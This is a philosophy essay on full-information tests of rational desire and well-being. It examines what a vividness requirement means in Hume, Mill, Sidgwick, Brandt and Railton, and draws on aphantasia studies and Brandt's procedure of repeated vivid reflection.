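# Vividness and first-hand experience in full-information tests of desire

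## Full-information tests and their demand for vividness

A full-information test counts a desire as rational, or its object as good for a person, if the person would have the desire when fully informed. Philosophers have used such tests since the nineteenth century, mostly in theories of well-being, to separate desires worth satisfying from those that persist only because of ignorance. Many of them think the person must also picture the facts vividly, feel their importance, or have lived through the outcomes.

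An example shows why someone might add a vividness requirement. A smoker knows and believes the mortality figures, but they don't move her. Then she sits with her uncle through his last weeks as he dies of lung cancer, and afterwards she no longer wants to smoke. If asked whether smoking kills, she would give the same answer as a year earlier, with the same numbers. She has changed, but it is hard to name a fact that she learned. She now knows how breathless he was and how long it took, but a leaflet could have told her that, and she would probably have read it as calmly as she read the figures. Or perhaps fright and grief changed her desire, in which case she is more upset but no better informed.

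Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a similar person, a twenty-year-old who knows they will greatly fear dying from lung cancer at sixty but doesn't worry because sixty is too far away.

### Which desires a fact can correct

Some desires change easily in response to facts. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, imagines someone who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on a coming trip. Her desire is instrumental, because she wants the snow only as a means. If she has to cancel the trip and realizes the snow will do her no good, she has no reason to keep hoping for it. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is intrinsic if it would persist when the person put all thought of its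 probable consequences out of mind. The wish for snow would not persist, but the smoker's wish for a cigarette very likely would, since she enjoys smoking. Her case is difficult because the mortality figures concern the consequences of smoking, and her desire does not depend on any view about those consequences.

*Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), gives the classic reason for thinking that facts can do no more than this. On Hume's account, a passion does not represent anything. Anger, like thirst or being more than five feet tall, is a condition a person is in, and it cannot be true or false. Only judgements can conflict with reason, so people can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, or when the person has chosen means that will not achieve the end. Even then the fault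 lies in the judgement. In Hume's example, someone wants a fruit for its excellent taste and stops wanting it once convinced that it tastes of nothing much. Where there is no such mistake, there is nothing to criticise, and Hume accepts that this applies to prudence too. It is not against reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". By this standard, the smoker was not open to criticism before her uncle died, because she had made no mistake.

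In another section of the *Treatise*, *Of the influence of the imagination on the passions*, Hume collects cases of vivid ideas moving people. A pleasure people have tasted affects them more than one they admit is greater but have never had. A fresh memory moves them more than a faded one. An orator can stir them over something whose value they had already acknowledged without much feeling. Hume's longest example comes from Greek history. Themistocles told the Athenians he had a plan that would greatly benefit the city but that he could not reveal in public, so they sent Aristides to hear it. The plan was to burn the fleet of the other Greek states in a nearby harbour. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the assembly rejected the plan unanimously. Historians admired this, but Hume was less impressed, because the Athenians knew only in general terms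 that the plan was advantageous and would have been more tempted had they known all the particulars. For Hume, vividness explains how strong a passion is but has no bearing on whether it is sound, and the Athenians made the better decision with the vaguer idea.

Hume also holds that belief is just a lively idea related to a present impression, which creates a complication for later writers too. If he is right, believing the mortality figures and having them vividly in mind differ only in degree, and the smoker may not have fully believed the figures.

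### The test in general form

Full-information theorists keep Hume's thought that desires answer to facts and try to get more criticism out of it. They take an actual person, A, and describe an improved version of the same person, A+. The test then says:

*X is good for A (or A's desire for X is rational, or A has reason to pursue X) if and only if A+ would want X for A.*

Replacing A's desires with those of A+ is called idealization, and its results depend almost entirely on how A+ is defined. On the usual account, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review of a paper by Connie Rosati, A+ comprehends "both intellectually and imaginatively" her situation and the various ways her life might go.

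Theorists idealize desires because getting what one actually wants can be no benefit. In Heathwood's example, someone who has unknowingly developed a severe cherry allergy wants a slice of cherry pie for its own sake. The test can also supply missing desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a person who has no wish to taste pineapple but would love it. For the theorists Sobel defends, the informed desire makes the pineapple good for this person, rather than just indicating that it was good already. The exact conditions on A+ therefore matter a great deal to them, because changing those conditions can change what is good for someone.

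Heathwood points out that one can explain the pie case without idealizing desires. One can say that eating the pie is good in itself for the person who craves it, but bad on the whole because the illness will frustrate many of that person's other desires. This reply has the advantage of not depending on how information would change the person's desires. The full-information theorist has to assume that knowing about the allergy would end the craving, and the smoker case shows that such assumptions can be wrong.

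Philosophers have put the schema to three uses. Most often it serves as an account of what is good for a person. Brandt used it to say which desires are rational. Bernard Williams's account of reasons for action belongs to the same family, and Sobel places David Lewis's theory of value alongside it. What it is rational to do can differ from what there is reason to do. In Derek Parfit's (2001) example, it may be rational for someone who falsely believes that the hotel is on fire to jump into the canal, although there is no reason to. Parfit adds that the two coincide for people who know the relevant facts, which probably explains why the same schema could be used for both. What is good for a person can still differ from both, even under full information. Someone who knew everything might want to give a kidney to a stranger, and Sobel notes that theories of well-being have usually set some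 informed desires aside to leave room for such self-sacrifice.

### How vividness came in

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that one pleasure is better than another, apart from its amount, if all or almost all who have experienced both prefer it. The fool and the pig may disagree with Socrates, but they know only their own side. If the competent judges disagree among themselves, the majority decides. Mill saw no other way to settle even which of two pains is more acute. The judges must also still be capable of enjoying both pleasures. This lets Mill discount people who were high-minded when young but later slid into idleness because, in Mill's view, they had lost that capacity before they made the choice.

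Mill has a panel of judges compare kinds of pleasure. Later authors replace the panel with a single improved person. They also disagree with Mill about the smoker. Mill says that people who ruin their health by indulgence while "perfectly aware" that health is the greater good do so from infirmity of character, which implies that the smoker knew enough but was weak.

Henry Sidgwick described such people differently in *The Methods of Ethics*. His example is a man who wants champagne that is sure to disagree with him. The bad effects are "fore-seen" but not "fore-felt", so the thought of them does not alter his desire as it should. This closely fits the smoker before her uncle's death, and it places the failure in how she represents the future, so her will may be as strong as anyone's.

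Sidgwick's second problem is that the thing desired may disappoint even if it has no bad effects. So the desirable is what a person would desire, with a strength proportional to its desirability, given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it will be like. For a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick needs a wider formula that includes consequences. The obvious candidate is whatever the person would seek if all the consequences of seeking it were foreknown and "adequately realised" in imagination. But this doesn't rule out ways of living that dull the people who follow them, who then die without regrets in the condition of a contented pig. To exclude these, the person has to foresee and imagine all the consequences of all the available courses, and compare them now, before any of them has had its effect on the person.

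Sidgwick allowed that this definition of a person's good was intelligible and contained only facts, actual or hypothetical, with no "dictate of Reason", but preferred an account that included such a dictate. Later theorists therefore took over a formula that Sidgwick had set aside. The word "adequately" is also a problem. If adequate realisation means enough to bring desire into line with the person's good, the definition is circular, and Sidgwick gives no other measure of adequacy.

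Philosophers revived the formula in the twentieth century. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls had people choose a plan of life after reviewing what it would be like to carry it out, an idea Heathwood traces to Sidgwick. Brandt called a desire irrational if the person would lose it after repeatedly bringing the relevant information to mind in an "ideally vivid way".

Most critics now discuss the version in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton gives A+ unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full information about A's constitution, circumstances and history, and "complete and vivid knowledge" of self and surroundings. A companion paper of the same year, *Facts and Values*, uses the phrase "fully and vividly informed". The test is what A+ would want A to want, which makes A+ an ideal adviser. Railton words it this way because A+ has no use for more information, while A may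 need some badly. James Griffin's example of caviar, which Heathwood quotes, raises the same problem for simpler versions. Someone with an educated palate would want caviar, but serving it to someone without one does not benefit them.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, but still wants Lonnie to want them. Railton says that facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear liquids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wish only picks out those facts. Railton also admits that giving people the knowledge and powers of A+ may disturb the psychology whose interests the method is meant to find, much as asking people about their preferences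 can change those preferences.

Vividness matters little in this example, because clear liquids are a means to feeling better and a doctor's note would be enough to tell Lonnie to drink them. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, pursues the point with another unhappy traveller, David, who could go to a music festival near his apartment. Suppose music would be good for him in itself. If idealized David favours the festival because of David's present love of music, then his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that. If the explanation is that David would come to love music once idealized, it is unclear why this should matter to the actual David, who may feel nothing for it. And if no list of descriptive facts tells us what idealized David would choose, Zhuang thinks the account rests on a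 personal desire that it has not explained. The last objection is the weakest, since there can be a fact about what David would want even if no observer can work it out. The other two are harder to answer, and they arise when something is good in itself, where a doctor's note would not help.

These authors' conditions differ more than their similar wording suggests. Williams and Lewis give imagination a part in forming the desires that count, while R. M. Hare applies the demand for vividness to moral argument, where the facts to represent include other people's suffering. A dash means that the author states no separate condition of that kind.

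| Author | True beliefs | Attention | Imagination | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | About the object and the means | — | — | — |
| Mill | Knowledge of both pleasures | — | — | Of both, with the capacity for both intact |
| Sidgwick | Accurate forecast of every course open | At the moment of choice | Consequences "adequately realised" | — |
| Brandt | Relevant available information | Repeated, at an appropriate time | Ideally vivid | — |
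| Railton | Full facts about self and circumstances | — | Unlimited powers, vivid knowledge | — |
| Lewis | — | — | Full imaginative acquaintance | — |
| Williams | No reliance on false beliefs | In deliberation | Can produce new desires | — |
| Hare | Facts, including how things are for others | — | Full representation of the other's situation | — |

Only Mill makes experience an explicit condition. The others may need it too, since someone who has never been short of breath may not be able to predict how it would feel, however good the information. Whether they do depends on whether a "vivid" fact is one that a person attends to, pictures, feels or remembers. It also matters whether vividness corrects desires or only changes them, as an orator can, and why desires formed under it should have any authority over the ones people have. Hare's use of the idea raises the further question of whether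 anyone who fully represented another's suffering would have to want it to stop, or could understand it completely and not care. The same question now arises for AI systems, which can hold a great deal of information about suffering and may feel none of it. Researchers have found representations of emotion concepts inside language models, but whether those amount to vividness in any of these senses is an open question.

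## What "vivid" can mean

A person who already believes a fact can come to have it vividly in mind in at least five ways, and theorists who require vividness seldom specify which they mean.

- Attention: the person is thinking of the fact now, and does not merely have it stored where a question would bring it out.
- Detail: the person represents the fact concretely, with the sights, sounds and smells that belong to it.
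- Feeling: thinking of the fact arouses an emotion in the person, such as fear or pity.
- Phenomenal knowledge: the person knows what the experience in question is like for whoever has it.
- Due weight: the fact influences the person's choices as much as it warrants.

### The smoker, the surgeon and the film

Attention does little to explain why the smoker changed after her uncle died. A year earlier she could recite the mortality figures, and she still wanted to smoke even while attending to them. At her uncle's bedside she gained detail and feeling together, so we can't tell from her case which of them changed her. She also gained less phenomenal knowledge than it may seem, because she learned what it is like to watch someone fight for breath, not what it is like to do so herself. It is unclear whether she now gives the risk its due weight. If she also stops seeing friends who smoke outdoors,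 she may be giving it too much.

A surgeon who sees injuries every day may feel very little about them. He knows them in more detail than almost anyone and attends to that detail for hours at a time. His choices are hard to fault, since he operates promptly, orders enough pain relief and wears a helmet on his bicycle. If vividness required feeling, he would count as badly informed about injuries, which is absurd. Even if his calm is a professional habit and he would be upset if he let himself, he can still have all the facts without the distress. He may nevertheless lack phenomenal knowledge if he has never been badly hurt.

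The third person has watched a film about a patient who wakes during an operation, unable to move or cry out, and feels all of it. This happens constantly in the film but rarely in real hospitals. The viewer weeps, and the next day cancels a hernia operation they need. Their thoughts about waking on the table are attentive, detailed and full of feeling, and they may have some idea of what it would be like. But they are wrong about how often it happens, and people can attend to a falsehood, picture it and weep over it as easily as a truth. A full-information test would need no clause about vividness to exclude the viewer's new desire, because the desire rests on a factual error.

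| Sense of "vivid" | Smoker, afterwards | Surgeon | Film viewer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes, as before | Yes | Yes | Causal force |
| Detail | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly false | Information, if accurate and new |
| Feeling | Yes | No | Yes | Causal force |
| Phenomenal knowledge | Of watching, not of dying | Perhaps not | Perhaps some | Information, though philosophers dispute this |
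| Due weight | Unclear | Yes | No | A verdict |

### Information and causal force

Attention alone adds no information. It can help a person connect two facts she already knows. The smoker, for example, might think of the figures and her daughter's age together and work out how old the girl would be when her mother died. But that new belief comes from an inference, which a fully informed person would already have drawn.

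"Detail" can mean either additional facts or the sensory form in which facts are presented. She learned an additional fact when she learned how long her uncle took to climb the stairs, because the mortality figures leave that out. But full information includes that fact in whatever form it comes. The sensory form itself probably adds no information. People who picture a scene from a description also invent much of the detail, such as the colour of the curtains in a hospital room, and what they invent is not evidence of anything.

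Feeling adds causal force, though how much depends, as Hume observed, as much on a person's temper as on the object, so the surgeon and the smoker can react differently to the same wound. The smoker may learn from her reaction that she minds dying more than she had thought, which is a fact about herself and not about lungs. Phenomenal knowledge is the best candidate for information missing from the figures, although philosophers disagree about whether it is knowledge of a fact and whether anyone can have it without the experience.

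Due weight gives the most natural verdicts on the surgeon and the film viewer, which makes it tempting to say that this is what "vivid" meant all along. But put it into the test and the result is:

*A's desire is rational if and only if A would have it when every fact influenced A's desires as much as it rationally should.*

The right-hand side now contains the notion that the test was supposed to explain. To apply the test to the smoker, we would first have to settle how much the risk of an early death should count against forty years of enjoyable cigarettes, and then we would no longer need to ask what her idealized self would want. The statement could still be true, but full-information theorists couldn't use it to reach a verdict on desires from facts about what people would want. Sidgwick's phrase "adequately realised" may have the same problem.

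The obvious repair is to measure influence without relying on a "should". For example, a test could require that a foreseen pain influence people as much as the same pain would if they felt it now. Sidgwick's complaint that the drinker has not "fore-felt" the hangover suggests something like this. Hume had a theory of how a thought comes to have such influence.

### Hume's force and vivacity

Hume divides the contents of the mind into impressions, such as an actual pain, and ideas, such as the thought of one, and distinguishes them by their "force and vivacity". In *Of the influence of belief*, he argues that people would foresee disasters and do nothing to avoid them if only impressions moved them, but would never have a moment's peace if every idea did, since images of good and bad things are always wandering through the mind. Instead, the ideas people believe affect them as impressions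 do, though less strongly. Hume infers from this that believing an idea makes it resemble an impression in force and vivacity, and on that basis he treats belief as just a lively idea.

This inference from similar effects to similar ideas leaves open how the ideas are similar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, some scholars think force and vivacity are about how a perception feels, and others think they are about how it behaves in the mind. The second reading gives the full-information theorist the measure they were looking for, since a thought of pain is then as vivid as possible when it moves a person as much as the pain itself would. This measure is clear enough, but it's a strange standard for choosing well. Hume himself says that impressions move people "in the highest degree", and people in pain often choose badly. A patient halfway through a tooth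 extraction may offer anything to make it stop, then be glad the next day that the dentist carried on.

Poetry raises a harder problem for Hume, one that also applies to film viewers. If belief is only vivacity, a good enough poem ought to make its readers believe it. In the first version of the passage, Hume comes close to accepting this for the poet, who in the heat of composition has a "counterfeit belief" that the least reflection dispels. In a later revision, he says that the excitement of poetry never feels the same as belief, even belief in something only slightly probable. A poetic description may include more of the circumstances than a history does and seem to present the object more vividly, but there is still "something weak and imperfect" about it. Hume adds that a person's agitation does not measure the force of what is going on in the mind.

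This keeps poetry apart from belief, but Hume has to give up the single scale. A poem can now be livelier than a history yet lack the solidity that comes with belief, so anyone who asks for a "vivid" representation has to specify whether they want liveliness or solidity. The film viewer has a lively representation and, on Hume's account, may well come to believe the film too. He thinks it is difficult to withhold assent from what an eloquent author paints, and remarks that a coward readily believes every report of danger. Hume thinks reflection can correct for this, much as people allow for distance when judging size. But then the person's reflection has to correct the vividness, which full-information theorists had hoped would itself do the correcting.

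### Whether vividness is one thing

Even the plain idea of a vivid mental picture is hard to define. The philosopher Amy Kind has examined whether "vividness" names any single feature of imagining and concluded that philosophers should stop relying on the word. Some of them use "vivid imagination" for the engaged kind of imagining that stirs emotion and action, in contrast to supposing something for the sake of argument. Kind sets that use aside and considers vividness as a matter of degree, where one imagining can be more vivid than another and nearly all are less vivid than perception. A definition has to be coherent, apply to both imagining and perceiving, and pick out a difference in how these experiences feel that people could plausibly mean by "vivid".

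Clarity, detail and colour each fail to explain vividness. When Kind pictures her absent spouse, the image isn't blurred the way a bedside clock is to someone who has just woken, and she can't find a better description of what it lacks. Detail is a more plausible explanation, because people who imagine a tiger usually can't say how many stripes it has, an example Kind takes from Daniel Dennett, whereas a tiger in plain view has a definite number. But someone may imagine a black panther with nothing left indefinite and still imagine the tiger more vividly. Vividness doesn't depend on colour either, because people can vividly imagine the shower scene from *Psycho* in black and white.

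The remaining possibility is that vividness is a mixture of features. The psychologist Cornoldi and colleagues identified six that contribute to people's ratings of vividness, including colour, richness of context and well-defined shape. Kind grants that some combination of such features might fit all her cases but doubts that anyone could work out the weights. This is the weakest part of her argument, since people talk sensibly about health without agreed weights for eyesight and blood pressure. But full-information theorists need more from the word "vivid" than ordinary speakers do. Brandt wanted information represented in an "ideally vivid way", and if vividness is a mixture, there may be no such ideal. Kind notes that anatomical drawings in textbooks leave out detail on purpose, so that what remains stands out. A surgeon learning an operation may be better off with such a drawing than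 with a photograph, and it is not obvious which is more vivid.

*Two kinds of imaginative vividness*, a reply to Kind, tries to defend the word "vividness" by distinguishing two meanings. One kind of vividness helps to explain how people might learn something by imagining it. The other is intensity, and an intense imagining need not resemble the real experience. The film viewer could imagine with any degree of intensity without having learned anything about operations.

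Psychologists mostly measure vividness with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire. It has sixteen items, which people rate from 1, for no image at all, to 5, for an image "perfectly clear and as vivid as normal vision". The top rating combines clarity and vividness. Joel Pearson, who studies imagery, says in Scientific American's *Does Not Being Able to Picture Something in Your Mind* that two people could have exactly the same inner experience and one might rate it 4 and the other 1.

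### People without mental images

The bottom of the scale is easier to interpret. People with aphantasia cannot voluntarily form mental images, or form only very faint ones. Delem (2026), in *The Linear Relationship Between Visual Imagery and Alexithymia Breaks*, cites estimates that about 1% of people have no visual imagery and another 3% have weak imagery. They do not report trouble understanding speech or writing, as *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* points out, so they can apparently take in a fact and attend to it without picturing it. This makes it possible to examine what picturing a fact adds.

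Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021), in *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, used several methods to confirm that their aphantasic participants lacked imagery. Participants then read frightening stories on a screen in a dark room and imagined the events, while the researchers recorded their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so tracks bodily arousal. Skin conductance climbed as the story went on in people with imagery but stayed flat in people with aphantasia. In a second experiment, which used frightening pictures instead of stories, the researchers found no such difference between the groups. The flat response to the stories therefore probably came from the lack of imagery rather than from generally weaker emotion.

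Both groups read the same words. If both understood them equally well, imagery gave the readers who had it a stronger bodily reaction but no more information about the story. But their understanding may have differed. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* also describes an experiment in which aphantasic readers of sentences about hand movements, such as pulling out a hair, failed to show the usual signs of simulating the movement. They may miss something without noticing. And the researchers measured sweat, whereas a full-information test concerns what the readers would want.

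A later experiment came closer to a change of attitude. Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025), in *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, showed 105 people a Christmas bauble and a banana box, ten times each. For each person, one object always came with an electric shock, at a strength the person had judged unpleasant but tolerable. At least an hour later, participants repeatedly thought about both objects on a spoken cue, without shocks. People normally lose a learned fear this way, and one long-standing theory is that this works because the mental image stands in for the real object. Thirty participants had aphantasia, 44 had ordinary imagery and kept their eyes closed, and 31 had ordinary imagery but stared at a bright white screen meant to disrupt it.

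All three groups lost the fear. At the start, thinking of the shock object produced larger skin responses than thinking of the harmless one, but by the end it did not. The results were about five and a half times as probable if the groups unlearned the fear alike as if they differed. Unlike the aphantasic readers in the story experiment, the aphantasic participants also had bodily reactions to a mere thought. They responded measurably to the shock object on about 6.7 of ten occasions, and the groups did not reliably differ. A likely reason is that these participants had felt the shocks, while the readers had only read words. But the aphantasic participants reported much less fear, averaging 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 30 for the closed-eyes group and 26 for the bright-screen group. Even "feeling" therefore needs to be divided into bodily arousal and felt fear, since people can have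 the arousal without much of the fear.

The study has two weak points. The bright screen seems to have done little to reduce vividness, because people who stared at it rated their images about as vivid as the closed-eyes group did. The researchers also dropped their planned exclusion rules because these would have left only 58 participants, although that smaller sample showed no group difference in how the fear faded either.

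Monzel and colleagues suggest that aphantasia may work like alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. If so, the aphantasic participants were more afraid than they realized. Delem pooled five datasets covering 1,478 people and found that, among those with at least some imagery, people with weaker imagery had higher alexithymia scores. But the 147 people with no imagery scored about the same as people with typical imagery. Earlier studies often grouped people with no imagery and people with faint imagery together, which would hide this difference. Delem's result makes it less likely that people without imagery are simply bad at noticing their fear, but it comes from questionnaires, which are a poor way to detect feelings that people fail to notice in themselves.

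Outside the laboratory, imagery seems to affect the form distress takes. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, people with aphantasia had about the same overall level of trauma symptoms after stressful events as a control group. They reported fewer intrusive memories and less avoidance, but more negative changes in mood and thinking, though all these differences were small. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, people with stronger imagery feel more empathy for those they read about, but not for those they see in pictures. Wicken and colleagues found a similar pattern for fear.

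### What a test requiring images would imply

Suppose the smoker has aphantasia. She can't picture her uncle's face, but she remembers that he had to rest on every landing, and she no longer wants to smoke. If a full-information test requires mental images, and her idealized self keeps her own psychology, then that self can never meet that requirement. None of her desires could then count as rational, including her desire not to smoke, and nothing could count as good for her.

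Theorists could avoid this by giving the idealized self the imagery that the smoker lacks, as Railton does by placing no limit on that self's imagination. But if Wicken and colleagues are right, that self would react to the same story with an arousal that the smoker never has. It might strongly want her to refuse an operation that she could read about calmly in detail. Railton's wording helps a little, because an ideal adviser considers what she should want and would know that she won't picture the operation beforehand. Still, the adviser would judge how bad the operation is while picturing it in full.

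At the other end of the scale from aphantasia, about 6% of people have extremely vivid imagery, according to estimates Delem cites. If more vivid images made desires better informed, these people would be the best judges of their own good, but the evidence from aphantasia gives no reason to think they are, though it does suggest that stories would frighten them more easily.

A more sensible requirement would be accurate detail in any form the person can use, such as pictures, words or a surgeon's practised knowledge of where the artery runs. The aphantasic smoker could meet this requirement, but so could anyone with enough further facts, which full information already includes. If vividness adds anything to those facts, it is probably phenomenal knowledge, which does not necessarily require mental images. Someone who has had a bad asthma attack presumably knows what it is like to be unable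 to breathe, even if they cannot picture the room where it happened.

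## Brandt's procedure of repeated vivid reflection

Brandt was more interested in how vividness affects people's desires than in what they learn from it. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing a desire by confronting it with relevant information, repeatedly, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. He called this procedure cognitive psychotherapy, and he considered a desire irrational if it would not survive it. As Sennett points out, the name is misleading, because Brandt did not mean the school of treatment that therapists call cognitive. He noticed that many treatments which change people's behaviour include confronting them with facts about what they want, and concluded that the facts themselves must have some effect on desires. His procedure keeps only this confrontation with facts, which a person can carry out alone by thinking.

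### The terms of the procedure

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of lecture notes, the information has to be available, meaning that the scientific theories and methods of the person's own time could supply it. So a smoker in 1800 who would have stopped at the first mention of lung cancer was not irrational, since nobody could have told her about it. That seems right about her rationality but wrong about her good, because the smoke harmed her lungs whether or not anyone knew. Railton, who wanted a theory of a person's good, lets the improved self know everything. Brandt also allows for people who lack some of the available information. As Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, which contains *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt calls a choice objectively rational if it uses all the relevant available information,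 and subjectively rational if it uses the beliefs that the person's own evidence supports.

For Brandt, a fact is relevant to a desire if bringing it to mind would change the desire. This keeps value judgements out of the definition, but *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives a good example of the drawback. Someone who wants to drink themselves into oblivion has read in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver, and still wants to as much as before. By Brandt's definition, the facts about the liver are irrelevant to this desire, so nobody can accuse the drinker of ignoring relevant facts. Piper is a little hard on Brandt here, because his procedure requires more than reading an article once, and the desire might begin to change on the tenth vivid repetition. If it never does, though, Piper is right that Brandt has no criticism left to make.

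"Ideally vivid" means only that the person takes in the information while alert, in plenty of detail, and without doubting that it is true. Of the five senses of "vivid" above, this covers attention and detail, and it adds firm belief. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, quotes a 1972 article in which Brandt had listed belief separately, asking people to bring the facts to mind "with full belief and maximal vividness". Brandt does not require the person to have lived through the outcome, but the thoughts must be pleasant or unpleasant to some degree, because otherwise they could not weaken a desire in the way his psychology describes.

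Most choices involve many facts, which are harder to represent vividly than one. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the example of wanting children, a desire that might not survive enough thought about dirty nappies, sleepless nights and squabbles. He adds that there are also considerations on the other side. The person would have to imagine the good parts, such as bedtime stories, as vividly as the nappies. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* quotes Brandt's admission that people cannot bring everything to mind at once, or even equally. He says they should come as close as they can, and accepts that they will fall short of ideal rationality.

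Finally, no one may introduce a value into the procedure. Brandt rules out the influence of someone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. If a desire disappears after an eminent doctor has called it disgusting, the doctor's opinion may have removed it, and Brandt wants to be able to say that the facts did. Piper replies that the procedure already favours thought over intuition and self-scrutiny over spontaneity, but does not treat this as an objection, since any rational discussion has to assume the same preferences.

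### How desires form and fade

None of this would help if, as Hume thought, information could not affect intrinsic desires. Brandt believed that people learn many of their desires by association and can unlearn them the same way. Piper describes three kinds of learning. In classical conditioning, something neutral accompanies something that people naturally like or dislike, and they begin to respond to the neutral thing in the same way. In direct conditioning, the thought of something pleasant repeatedly coincides with something unpleasant, until people want to avoid the pleasant thing. In generalization, people who have learned to like one thing also come to like similar things, and like them more the more similar they are.

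Desires can fade through counterconditioning, in which something unpleasant replaces the pleasant thing that first made the object appealing. They can also fade through inhibition, in which a neutral thing once paired with a pleasant one keeps appearing without it and gradually loses its appeal. In discrimination, which Piper considers the most important for Brandt's argument, people remind themselves how the thing they like differs from others that resemble it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* includes the example of an infant who learns to connect condensed milk with being cared for, and grows into an adult with an overwhelming craving for condensed milk and no time for friends. Brandt would call this craving irrational because care and condensed milk have no necessary connection, and the adult could learn to tell them apart.

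The theory also suggests why timing matters. If associations form between things that occur close together, the reminder should come while the person is thinking about what they want. A drinker who thinks about liver disease on Tuesday morning and whisky on Friday night would therefore not come to associate them.

Brandt lists four ways in which desires arise by mistake:

- False belief: someone wants to be a stockbroker because their parents want them to be financially secure for life, then discovers that the parents mostly want them to be happy.
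- Culture or advertising in place of experience: someone dislikes a low-prestige occupation that they might find satisfying if they tried it.
- An untypical example: a dog once bit someone, who now expects all dogs to bite.
- Early deprivation: someone wants wealth because they grew up poor, or power because they once had none.

Hume could have criticised the would-be stockbroker, who is wrong about what the parents want. But suppose the person bitten by the dog learns that most dogs never bite anyone, and still can't bear dogs. Hume would then have no mistake to criticise, but Brandt can still ask whether the aversion would survive if the person kept going over what they now believe.

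Piper doubts that this would work on desires that come from deprivation. People who grew up poor may think about their childhood and want wealth all the more, as something to congratulate themselves on. Such a desire is on Brandt's list of mistakes but passes his test, so it counts as rational. The list can only suggest which desires are likely to fail. A bad origin also need not count against a desire. A belief may begin as a prejudice, but if evidence later supports it, the person can come to hold it on good grounds. Shope complains that Brandt ignores the same possibility for desires.

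### An aversion to a trade

Suppose Ruth would make a good electrician but cannot stand the idea. When she was a child, her father, a solicitor, was always polite to the electrician until the front door closed, and then said something withering.

Ruth first has to check that the aversion is intrinsic. She puts aside the pay, the hours and what her father would say if she took up the trade, and finds that she still recoils from it. Brandt's psychology easily explains this. When she was eight, Ruth had no feelings about wiring but found her father's contempt unpleasant, and she experienced the two together often enough that the thought of wiring became unpleasant by itself. Her dislike also generalized to the idea of plumbing.

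Next she finds out what electricians earn, how they spend their days and how many would choose the trade again. She remembers that she enjoyed rewiring a lamp. She also notes that her father never did such work or asked anyone who had, and that the contempt came from him and not from the job. She may not tell herself that her father was a snob, because "snob" is evaluative language. She also may not rely on the opinion of a friend she admires, or reward herself with chocolate when the trade begins to appeal to her.

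On several evenings, while she is wide awake, Ruth imagines doing the work in detail. She lifts the floorboards, finds the fault and sees the lights come back on. She still recoils, but nobody sneers at her. Each time, she reminds herself of the difference between the job and what her father said about it. If Brandt is right, her aversion should weaken, partly because nothing unpleasant follows the thought and partly because she is learning to separate the work from her father's remarks.

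If she no longer minds the idea after a month, her aversion was irrational all along. She may even want to do the work, and this new desire would be rational, because Brandt counts desires that the procedure would produce as rational, as well as those that would survive it. If she feels exactly as she did before, her aversion is rational, even though it has the same cause and her father knew no more about electricians. If her sister lost the same aversion after going through the same steps with the same facts, the sister's aversion would have been irrational. Sennett objects that Brandt considers only how a person reacts to the facts, and never whether the reaction is appropriate to those facts or how others react.

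### What "would not survive" means

Brandt knew that some desires would survive reflection only because people had learned them so early and so firmly that nothing could change them, and he accepted that these "qualify as rational". Sennett finds this intolerable because it makes a compulsive eater's desire to eat rational even when he is fully aware of the danger, and likewise an alcoholic's desire to drink after losing family, job and friends. Brandt could reply that calling a desire rational only means that facts cannot remove it, and that drinking may still be irrational given everything else the alcoholic wants. But Brandt also proposes to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire, so he cannot easily treat the label as unimportant. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that the procedure leaves unchanged. That seems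 to describe the alcoholic's desire better, although it would leave Brandt with far fewer rational desires.

The definition may also count too many desires as irrational. Any learned desire differs in some way from the experience that first made it appealing, so people could always remind themselves of the difference. Brandt saw that doing this repeatedly might conceivably weaken a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness. He replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it".

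Piper argues that this reply does not distinguish desires that would actually fade from desires that we can conceive of as fading, because "would" already refers to an imagined situation. Piper thinks a real distinction would need the word "will", and then Brandt would have to wait and see what happened to each desire. The logical part of this argument fails. We can conceive of a steel cup shattering on a kitchen floor, but it would not shatter, and that is a fact about steel even if nobody ever drops the cup. There can also be a fact about whether a man's affection for his mother would fade. The practical part is stronger. People know how steel behaves because they have often dropped it, but hardly anyone has put a liking for Christmas carols through Brandt's procedure. Yet Brandt wants to say in advance that certain desires, including benevolent ones, would survive it.

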